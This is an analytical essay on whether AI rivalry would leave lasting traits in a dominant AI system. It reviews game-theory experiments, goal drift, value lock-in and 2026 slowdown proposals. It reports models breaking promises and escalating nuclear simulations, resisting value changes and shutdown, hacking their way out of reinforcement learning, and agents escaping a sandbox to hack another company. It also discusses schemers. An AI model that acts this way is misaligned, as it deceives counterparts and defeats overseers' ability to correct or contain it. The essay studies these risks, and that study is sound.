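Most agents that attacked did so before they had learned anything about their opponent, much as commitment-race arguments predict. Knowing when the game would end destroyed cooperation because agents worked backwards from the last period. They reasoned that both should attack then, since there is no future to protect, which leaves nothing to protect in the period before, and so on. Anthropic's Sonnet never went to war in the basic game or the one with messages, but always did when it knew which period was the last. Contenders that expect one of them to dominate soon may be in a similar position,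 although they wouldn't know the exact date.

Messages helped even though they weren't binding. In one game, a GPT-5 agent proposed that neither side attack without announcing it one period in advance. But language models often break their commitments. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of agents running the same model announced commitments in repeated games. In a game about contributing to a shared pot, GPT agents broke 97 percent of their commitments in the first of ten rounds and 5 percent in the last. In a game about diners sharing a bill, they broke about 97 percent on average and hardly improved.

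Payne's simulation involved explicit threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each leader assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from nuclear signals to strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, although models sometimes reduced their level of violence. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of its more serious escalations. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, then won six of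 eight games with a deadline. In two of those eight games, a simulated accident turned its large escalations into all-out war.

These results depend partly on the roles and scenarios the models were given. Every game had a winner, so conceding made a model more likely to lose. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Because the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other details in those scenarios.

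In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice instead of having them play to win, and found much less nuclear violence than in Payne's games. Eight models answered 9,514 multiple-choice prompts five times each, giving about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 percent of responses, depending on the model, but an actual strike in fewer than 2 percent. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's games. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to escalate, but the contrast shows how much the set-up can matter.

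Repeating a question also often changed the answer. All five responses agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The rate of nuclear recommendations was 10 percent when the advice was for the United States and 31 percent when it was for North Korea, which may partly reflect the countries' real policies. In a follow-up test on arms control, 14 of 24 responses rejected the listed choices and proposed conditional cooperation instead, so forced choices can hide a willingness to bargain.

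Jensen and colleagues attribute a tendency to a model only if it persists when irrelevant details change. By that test, the crisis simulations are weak evidence that any model has a tendency to make threats or seek revenge. A model asked to play a ruthless leader may write what such a leader would say, and Chupilkin warns against treating the agents' written reasoning as direct access to a stable state of mind. But role-play could do damage if someone put a model in charge of a real conflict and gave it a similar role.

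Consistent differences over many games are better evidence. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. After a partner had cooperated, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 93 percent of the time. After a betrayal, Gemini's rate fell to 0.3 percent and Claude's to 4.5 percent. Affonso calls the Gemini model a grudge-holder, but neither model forgave often. Claude and Gemini models differed more in the last of ten rounds, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro never did.

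These tendencies can change quickly. Cooperation fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, but it rose from 8 to 57 percent over four generations of Google's Flash models. The newest models were tested only once in each combination of game and opponent, so their individual figures are uncertain. Still, changes this large suggest that a singleton's readiness to retaliate could depend heavily on which generation of models was competing when the rivalry ended.

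### What might remain after a conflict

A threat or commitment could affect the world after the rivalry in three ways. First, the surviving system might keep a disposition, such as a readiness to punish anything it regards as bullying. That could be dangerous for people who later tried to correct the system or asked for a larger share of resources. It is unclear whether the disposition would last without rivals to maintain it.

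A promise or treaty might also remain after the winner no longer wants to keep it, but only if something still enforces it, such as the winner's own design or machines it can't alter. A promise to a rival that no longer exists is especially fragile, because nobody is left to complain if the winner breaks it. Threats can survive too. A device built to retaliate if its owner lost could still do so after the owner was gone, when retaliating would no longer influence anyone. Some researchers therefore propose *surrogate goals*, which would direct threats at something less important.

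Material damage can last without a disposition or an enforcer to sustain it. Even a singleton with excellent values would inherit a world in which people had died and cities were in ruins. The deaths would be permanent, but some other losses would be temporary. An economy that doubled every year would make up for the destruction of 20 percent of all resources in about four months.

Damage could also decide who wins. Suppose two leading contenders have 40 units of strength each and a third has 20. If the leaders fight and each loses 60 percent of its strength, each has 16 left, and the third takes the lead with its original 20.

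### Would capable agents make such mistakes?

One reply is that an AI capable of taking over the world would not make such a foolish commitment. It could see that rivals might be making commitments too, and the prospect of enormous damage from a war would make it cautious.

It could also find better commitments. In the example with conflicting rules of fairness, B thinks A deserves about 0.63, A demands 0.66, and war would give A 0.56. B could bind itself to accept A's demand with a probability of two thirds and fight otherwise. A would then expect about 0.63, so it would gain nothing by inventing a rule that favoured it. If the disagreement was honest, they would fight one time in three instead of every time. A one in three chance of war is still a terrible risk, but the example shows that an agent can resist exploitation without making war certain.

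Kokotajlo answers that agents may commit before they are wise enough to find such solutions, because waiting puts them at a disadvantage. Their developers might also commit for them. A company or government could instruct an early system never to accept less than a certain share, and later systems might inherit the rule.

Torges adds that nobody has to choose the rule. Training may fix an AI's ideas of fairness and also its *priors*, the beliefs it holds before seeing any evidence about a particular rival. These priors could depend on the random numbers that training started from or on which other agents the AI happened to meet. One AI might then think its threat was credible while its rival thought it was a bluff. Even intelligent AIs might not correct the error in time, because a rival that has never carried out a threat might be bluffing or might never have had a reason to carry one out.

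A more capable successor could discard a rule that it recognised as a mistake. But if training had made a particular standard of fairness one of its goals, it might judge every alternative by that standard and see no mistake to correct.

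## Would a dominant system keep what the rivalry gave it?

According to Premise 4, the dominant party keeps the traits it has when it wins. That depends heavily on whether those traits are strategies or intrinsic goals. Suppose an AI deceived its rivals, seized their resources and punished anyone who crossed it. If it did this only to win, it can stop once it has won. If it came to value power or punishment for its own sake, winning gives it no reason to stop, and nobody is left to restrain it. The distinction between strategies and intrinsic goals also applies to good traits such as fairness.

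A strategy can also outlast the rivalry, because a singleton may worry about future rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that, with few resources, a dominant institution could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, a competing institution or a settlement beyond its reach. An AI that doesn't value cruelty might therefore go on suppressing people who could one day challenge it. Unlike an AI that valued punishment, it would stop if it found a way to stay safe that used fewer resources.

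### How a strategy can become a goal

Training rewards a system's behaviour, whatever its motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of motive that could produce the same behaviour in training. A "fitness-seeker" wants whatever gets it selected, such as a high reward, for its own sake. A "schemer" wants power in the long run and behaves as training rewards because that gets it deployed. A "kludge" is a bundle of narrower drives that happened to earn rewards, such as a drive to flatter the user. During a rivalry, all three might bully weaker systems whenever bullying was rewarded. Afterwards, the schemer would turn to its long-term goal, while the kludge might go on bullying because that was one of its drives.

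Developers can separate these motives only with cases in which ruthlessness doesn't help the AI. If it helps in 99 of every 100 training exercises, an AI that is always ruthless and one that is ruthless only when it helps will act differently in just one of them. Training could also easily produce the AI that is always ruthless because its rule is simpler: it doesn't have to work out whether ruthlessness will help.

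*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the term *intrinsification* for cases where an AI adopts a means, such as making money or gaining power, as a permanent goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) looked for early signs of this in language models that managed a simulated investment fund. The models' overall goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned, but their instructions were to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal. Once the fund met a target, the models had to notice that the profit phase was over, buy low-emission stocks and sell the others.

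The longer the models had pursued profit, the worse they did at switching back. GPT-4o mini strayed substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. The models seem to have been copying their own earlier behaviour, since filling their history with meaningless answers also made them stray. Each step of profit-seeking gave them another example to copy.

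*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models almost completely resisted pressure that had moved GPT-4o mini away from its goal. But when these models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been mismanaging, many of them continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. Some put new money into the right stocks but never sold the wrong ones they had inherited. Similarly, a dominant system might stop building weapons and surveillance systems when the rivalry ended but never dismantle those it already had.

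In both experiments the goals came from a prompt and the models' weights stayed fixed, so neither shows training turning a means into an end. A better test would make ruthlessness useless, convince the AI that it really was useless, and check whether the AI stopped being ruthless. The last rounds of Affonso's games, when nobody could retaliate, were a small version of this test. An AI that accepts a loss to punish someone when it has nothing to gain probably has a habit or an intrinsic goal. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because a schemer would also behave well until it was sure the test was over.

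### Why an AI might protect its goals

An AI that can redesign itself will normally judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and that considers whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. It keeps its present goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument well known, and it applies to cruel goals as much as to kind ones.

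The usual exceptions involve other agents. A stronger AI could give the paperclip maker an ultimatum to change its goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, which would make others readier to deal with it. Neither exception applies to a singleton, because it has no stronger or equal AI to deal with. If these are the main exceptions, an AI's goals are much easier to change during the rivalry than after it has won, as premise 4 requires.

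The argument is weaker for an AI with several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together. The same is true of preserving goals. An AI that wants to make paperclips but also wants to respect its makers' wishes has a reason to accept a change they ask for. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that the philosopher Gallow, who has criticised the broader theory behind this argument, still finds a bias towards preserving desires.

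### How a singleton could preserve its values

An AI that wants to keep its goals also needs a way to preserve them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI would make this possible for a very wide range of values. Written laws and scriptures record only a little of what their writers thought, so later readers have to guess how to apply them to new problems. A digital mind could be preserved whole and asked how its values apply. If an institution stored copies in many places and used standard error-correcting codes, accidental damage would almost never change them.

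Learning is a bigger problem than damage. A working AI has to learn about new situations, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in people, new experiences might shift them. The institution could consult a fresh copy of the original AI before every important decision. It could also let many AIs with different experiences vote. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of having drifted on some question, a majority of three will be wrong 2.8 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven about 0.03 percent. Voting doesn't help if the same experience misleads all of them, so the institution would still need fresh copies that haven't had that experience.

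Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They are less sure of this than of the claim about storage, and they argue only that such stability is feasible, not that anyone would choose it. Such stability also requires a way to give an AI the intended goals. A contender that won without solving that problem could copy itself exactly but might not be able to build a more capable successor that shared its goals. It could take its time solving the problem, though, because no rival could overtake it in the meantime.

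Will MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, describes how a dominant power might preserve a constitution. The dominant power would give an AGI the goal of enforcing the constitution and the means to do so, perhaps by making every military and police robot obey the AGI. It would also periodically reload the original AGI to check that later versions still understood the text as intended. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means. Two states could enforce a treaty the same way, so a bargain that ended a rivalry might remain in force long after the balance of power behind it had disappeared.

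Other technologies would remove the usual causes of political change. Dictators die, but a digital copy of Stalin could have ruled indefinitely and filled the army and police with more copies of himself. Regimes also have to win over each new generation, but a regime that designed its citizens could make them loyal from the start and would hardly need to watch them. People might even alter their own minds to make a belief unshakeable, perhaps to prove their devotion to a cause. And once a civilisation has discovered nearly everything it can, no new invention will upset the existing order.

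Even a division of power could last. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first may keep them. Contenders that divided space between them, as in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, might then make the results of their bargain permanent while each kept its own goals.

A singleton would not need all these tools when it won. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for when a government secure for 10 years uses that time to become secure for another 20, and then for another 40. If the government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first period, and this chance halves in each later one, it has about an 81 percent chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 10 percent in every period, it has only a 35 percent chance of surviving the first ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will eventually fall. To have a chance of lasting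 forever, the government needs the risk to shrink fast enough for its sum over all periods to be finite, and longer periods alone don't ensure this. The same kind of condition decides whether one colour can monopolise an urn.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures uncertainty, so he expects events before 2100 to settle about a third of the present uncertainty about how well the future will go. By coincidence, the first draw from a Pólya urn with one ball of each of two colours also reduces variance by a third. The variance of one colour's final share falls from 1/12 to an expected 1/18, and its expected share moves from a half to either a third or two thirds. A change of this size matters a great deal but leaves most of the outcome open.

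The estimate is a personal judgement and covers every way this century might shape the future, not just rivalry between AI systems. MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover, so the estimate is more relevant to singletons that people control than to ones that replace people.

### Whether later training erases early traits

Developers train models in several stages, and a dominant system might keep redesigning itself, so later changes could remove any trait the rivalry produced. This objection holds only if someone wants the trait gone and the later training affects it.

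In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model's opinions change during two stages of training, first as it learns from example answers and then as it learns to prefer some answers over others. When a small Llama model learned from real conversations with ChatGPT, the share of neutral answers it gave about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of that training. The second stage usually changed opinions much less. The strong effect of early training resembles Pólya's urn, where early draws matter most.

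The values the model learned in the first stage of training lasted partly because, in the standard datasets used for the second, the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues made preference data with a clear contrast in values, the second stage could change the model's values too. A trait from the rivalry might likewise survive a lot of later training because none of that training was about it.

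In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained opinions into a model and then tried to remove them. Using survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagree, they made eleven versions of a Llama model, ranging from completely Republican to almost completely Democratic. They then trained each version further by several methods.

| Further training | Effect on the model's original preference | Closest urn |
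|---|---|---|
| More example answers, evenly mixed | Brings every version close to an even balance | The urn that adds the opposite colour |
| Choosing between pairs of answers, evenly mixed | Leaves each version close to where it started | Pólya's urn |
| Methods that include reinforcement learning | Cannot balance some versions with any mixture | The squared urn, after one colour has a large lead |

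The last result may simply reflect the kind of reinforcement learning that Liu and colleagues used, which compares several answers from the same model. If the model gives the same answer every time, the comparison gives it almost nothing to learn from. A strong enough habit can therefore survive this training even if the model does nothing deliberate to preserve it.

A model's history also affected how easily its opinions could be changed. Some versions started out neutral and later became Republican, while others were Republican throughout. When Liu and colleagues tried to change the models' answers, one method that left the weights alone succeeded 10 percent of the time with the first group and 2 percent with the second. Another method, which altered the weights, succeeded 36 percent of the time with the first group and 20 percent with the second. So two systems that behave alike at the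 end of a rivalry may not be equally easy to correct.

The first round of training often turned a moderate majority opinion in the data into a larger majority in the model's answers. If the next model were trained on those answers, one side might eventually take over, as in the squared urn. When the models reasoned before answering, their opinions stayed roughly in proportion to the data, which is closer to Pólya's rule.

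Other studies have found that models tend to return to what they learned in *pretraining*, the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this tendency elasticity, and found that models with deeper alignment training returned faster when researchers tried to reverse that training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes the effect to the size of the pretraining data, which is far larger than any later set of examples. Elasticity works like the urn that adds the opposite colour, except that the model returns to its pretraining behaviour instead of to an even balance. Ruthlessness that a model learned only in a late stage might therefore fade, but not if it came from the pretraining data.

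Pretraining can have lasting effects, though not always the expected ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a model whose pretraining data included extra text about well-behaved AI, and which then received the same later training as an ordinary model. The model with the extra text chose misaligned answers 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. But a model that had read extra text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because later training can more easily target behaviour that a model already knows. MacAskill's third condition is that an effect must change the future in a predictable direction. A rivalry could have a lasting effect on the singleton and still fail this condition, if no one could predict whether the effect would be good or bad.

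Early exposure can also affect how a model responds to bad training later. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes models that learned to misbehave on one narrow task and then misbehaved on others. Earlier exposure to misaligned responses increased this spread from about 7 to 15 percent on the hardest task but made little difference on the easiest.

A trait may leave a trace even after training seems to have removed it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that later training can reverse a model's alignment, but that the model regains it unusually quickly when it is trained on similar examples again. Experiments with misalignment showed the same pattern. So a singleton that had lost its hostility to rivals might quickly regain it if a new challenger appeared.

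Most of these experiments used small models, and several concerned opinions rather than a desire for power. They show that there is no general rule for whether a trait survives.

### Whether models resist having their goals changed

A system might also try to keep its goals from changing. In 2024, as Arike and colleagues recount, researchers found that Claude 3 Opus sometimes tried to prevent changes to its values even though no prompt had told it to. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models can learn to resist reinforcement learning by avoiding the actions it would reward, but the paper tested this on abilities, not values.

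*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) examines a more direct kind of resistance. Researchers trained models on single answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving, for example because a shutdown would lose unfinished work. They then tested the models in 36 longer scenarios where someone planned to shut them down, replace them or lock them out. The models argued for their own preservation, most strongly when the training answers had described a personal stake in survival. A disposition trained in ordinary chat can therefore carry over to situations where people try to correct a system. But the researchers trained this disposition deliberately, so the result doesn't show that rivalry would produce it.

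If rivalry did make an AI resist replacement, its other traits could last longer too. Such an AI keeps its sense of fairness, its grudges and its odd verbal habits along with its main goals. The squared urn is the closest model, because the AI can resist better as it grows stronger, so people become less likely to undo what came earlier.

### Whether reflection leads to the same place

A singleton would have a long time to think, and might come to see the values it acquired in a struggle for survival as crude or mistaken. If every thoughtful singleton ended up with similar values, the rivalry would affect only the years before the singleton reached them. Similarly, in the urn that adds the opposite colour, early draws have no lasting effect on the proportions of the colours.

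Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention two ways this might happen. There may be moral truths that any sufficiently careful thinker would discover. Or an AI might reason that similar minds in distant parts of the universe will decide as it does, so they would all do better by serving a compromise among their values. Either possibility could undermine the three researchers' claim that many different values can be made permanent, at least for institutions that take philosophy seriously. An institution that wanted to keep its values could ban the lines of thought that might change them.

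The objection therefore assumes that all these lines of thought reach the same conclusion, that the singleton keeps following them, and that its conclusions change what it wants. The last assumption could fail, since the paperclip AI could accept that ecosystems matter morally and still choose whatever produced more paperclips. Human values are less neatly organised, and present AI systems don't seem to have a single fixed goal either, so arguments may have more effect on them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* suggests that reflection could even be the main source of AI motives, much as culture explains many human desires that natural selection does not.

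Rivalry could still influence how well a singleton reflects. MacAskill points out that moral progress often depends on open debate, and that a dictator never has to hear an opposing view. If a contender's rivals spent years trying to manipulate it, it may also have learned to distrust any argument for changing its goals, and that distrust could last even after the arguments became honest.

### Whether values drift without rivals

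A singleton's values might also keep changing for no good reason. It could contain millions of AIs that competed for computing power or influence, and the more ambitious ones might gradually change the values of the whole system. If it suppressed all internal competition, it might decay instead, because nobody would have a reason to point out its mistakes. This objection assumes that the singleton can't or doesn't want to prevent drift with fresh copies and votes.

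Drift in a singleton's values doesn't necessarily cancel the effect of the rivalry. If the values are as likely to move one way as the other, the future becomes harder to predict, but the starting point still shifts the average outcome, as in Pólya's urn. The effect disappears only if something pulls different singletons towards the same values. If such a pull removed 1 percent of the difference between two possible singletons each year, 37 percent would remain after a century and about 0.004 percent after a thousand years. The rivalry would then matter a lot to the people alive at the time but very little over the long run.

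### Whether people could still correct it

People might notice what was wrong with the singleton and fix it. They may well be able to if it is a democratic government or a group of people who command AI. If it is an AI that can prevent any threat to its supremacy, they can fix it only if it lets them. Its willingness to accept correction would then be a trait that had survived both the rivalry and the victory. So this objection doesn't entirely refute premise 4, because it relies on at least one good trait lasting.

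It also assumes that people's judgement stays independent of the system they are correcting. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied what happens when it does not. In their model, people ask an AI for its view and revise their own, while the AI learns its view from theirs. Neither side realises that it is partly hearing its own opinion repeated. With one AI and N − 1 people, the group settles on a false belief if

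(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. With 100 people, the threshold is reached when each side gives the other's view a tenth of its stated weight.

The product on the left is the factor that multiplies an opinion's weight each time it travels from the people to the AI and back. If it is 0.9, an early mistake keeps only about half a percent of its weight after 50 round trips, and the group finds the truth, as in the urn where early accidents fade. If it is 1.1, the mistake has about 117 times its original weight after the same number of trips. The final belief then depends mainly on what people happened to think at the start, so different groups settle on different answers, as different Pólya urns settle on different shares. A large population might still stay below the threshold, because people usually give less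 weight to each opinion in a large group.

Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that summarised their views. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion, which is more like the squared urn. The evidence from real users is mixed. In about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downwards when new versions replaced old ones. When the researchers followed individual users, all six measures changed in the same direction, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers do not know what caused the drops.

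If the effect is real, a dominant system's values could persist even if people had the power to change them and the AI didn't resist. An AI that came out of a rivalry thinking harsh punishment was normal might pass that view on to the people it advised, who would then see no reason to correct it. Fact-checking and other sources of evidence outside the loop work against this, but Qiu and colleagues leave open how strong they are.

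## Would slowing the race help?

Slowing the AI race can mean three things: AI capabilities grow more slowly, the contenders are under less pressure to beat one another, or nobody becomes dominant until later. A policy can achieve one of these without the others. If all the leading developers joined a single project, the pressure to compete would disappear, but they might reach superintelligence sooner by combining their chips and staff. Better defences against cyberattack could postpone dominance without slowing research. If developers had to test each finished model for three months before selling it, customers would get it later, but developers could still use it in the meantime to build its successor.

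Extra time lets researchers study their systems and lets governments negotiate. But if the contenders compete as hard as before, it also gives selection longer to act. The size of this effect depends on how many generations of models fit into the extra time. Suppose a limit on computing power keeps capabilities constant for two years, while developers release a new generation under the limit every three months. Over those eight extra generations, a trait that gives systems a 2 percent advantage spreads only from 1 percent of systems to 1.2 percent, while a trait that makes systems leave twice as many copies as others spreads from 1 percent to 72 percent.

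A slowdown that makes each generation take longer doesn't have this effect. If superintelligence is 20 generations away, doubling the time between generations gives people twice as long to examine each model but doesn't change the number of generations. Habits that agents pick up from shared files would have longer to spread, though, since they can spread without a new model.

Even a short delay could change who wins. When a typical leader stays ahead for about seven weeks, a four-month delay is long enough for the lead to change twice.

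### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the text, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter.

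Over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its frontier development in response, and its chief scientist wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models. He now believes an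 extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises them:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models;
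- evaluators embedded in the companies;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build a more advanced one;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, as Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported.

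President Trump had already rejected the September proposal. He called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). China's reaction was also hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, which saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Other critics wanted to go much further, including Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

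Congress had enacted none of this by early December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas might become law, although 64 percent of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast. One pending bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. Several states had passed their own AI laws.

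The main national agreement was an accord that six technology executives signed at the White House in September. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court. But the government had other ways to delay a model. Fortune (2026) reported in July that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks.

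### What a waiting period would do

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model already allowed, which is only slightly behind the new one. These results come from a single takeoff model, but both delays are far shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

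A wait would do more to limit the most extreme takeoffs. If every model has to wait 60 days before it helps build the next, there can be at most six such steps a year, however fast the models are. At that rate, the 232 generations in the earlier example of selection would take 38 years. With a 14-day wait, the limit is 26 steps a year. But Anthropic's rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, so developers could still breed and discard any number of smaller experimental models.

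Making every developer wait also would not shrink the prize for winning, which is one of the two causes of racing in Gan's model. They would still have a reason to cut corners whenever the rules let them work.

### Agreements between competitors

AI companies could try to agree on a slower pace without waiting for Congress, but American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among three AI companies to release fewer models resembles one among three steelmakers to make less steel, even if the AI companies' reason is safety. An agreement to share test methods would be easier to defend than one on release dates. Amodei said in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

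A law that made every company wait would largely avoid the problem, because companies obeying the same law have not made a deal with one another. It would also bind companies that would never have joined a voluntary agreement, which is Amodei's argument for legislation.

The legal difficulty arises because antitrust law protects competitive pressure, which usually benefits customers, while a safety agreement is meant to reduce it. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe openly accept this conflict in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set and enforce common standards. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to valuable markets and higher prices paid by governments. Those benefits could also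 help members keep new competitors out.

### Checking that a slowdown is real

Outsiders can't easily confirm a voluntary slowdown. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining its next model, or will see the actual one. The company did disclose a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. The 14-day rule is harder to check because it exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

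Amodei's answer is embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Companies might also choose lenient evaluators. To prevent this, Anthropic has proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, according to The Decoder.

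Even honest evaluators could miss the danger. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do in the future. If so, case-by-case approval could give companies official permission to continue dangerous work.

Verification between countries is harder still. Vaynman and Volpe compare AI with nuclear technology, which needs distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe. AI's military and civilian uses are so closely connected that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore want states to make military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks. This might make an arms race less confusing, but it would not show whether anyone had slowed down.

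AI might eventually help with this. *On the emergence of history's reins* suggests that AI inspectors could have extensive access without leaking what they saw. An inspector might examine a whole data centre and report only whether its owner had kept the agreement. Both sides would first have to trust the inspector, which is the same problem two AIs would face when checking a jointly designed successor.

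The temptation to cheat also grows as progress speeds up. If capabilities double every six months, a developer that secretly skips a 60-day wait can do its research with a model about 1.26 times as capable as the one it is supposed to use. If they double every month, the model is four times as capable.

Ordinary penalties may not deter developers from cheating on an agreement to slow down. Suppose a developer gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 30 if it is caught. Inspectors then have to catch at least a quarter of all cheats to make cheating unprofitable. If the gain is 1,000 because cheating could win control of the world, they have to catch about 97 percent. A cheat that had already become a singleton could also refuse to accept the penalty.

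### If only some contenders slow down

If only the scrupulous contenders pause, everyone else gains an advantage. The pause could then produce a more reckless singleton than an open race would. Supporters of a slowdown disagree about how serious this problem is between the United States and China.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies so closely. The article calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Drafting includes distillation, theft, and using methods that American companies have already shown to work. An American slowdown would therefore slow Chinese developers too.

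The size of this effect depends on the policy. Limits on computing power or on automated research would probably shrink the United States' lead but not eliminate it. If American companies instead held back each finished model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. But capabilities would keep growing inside the American laboratories.

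Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. This is compatible with ChinaTalk's conclusion. On ChinaTalk's figures, if American developers stopped completely, China might reach their present level six to 14 months later. The United States may be able to slow down for months by itself, but slowing down for years would need China's cooperation.

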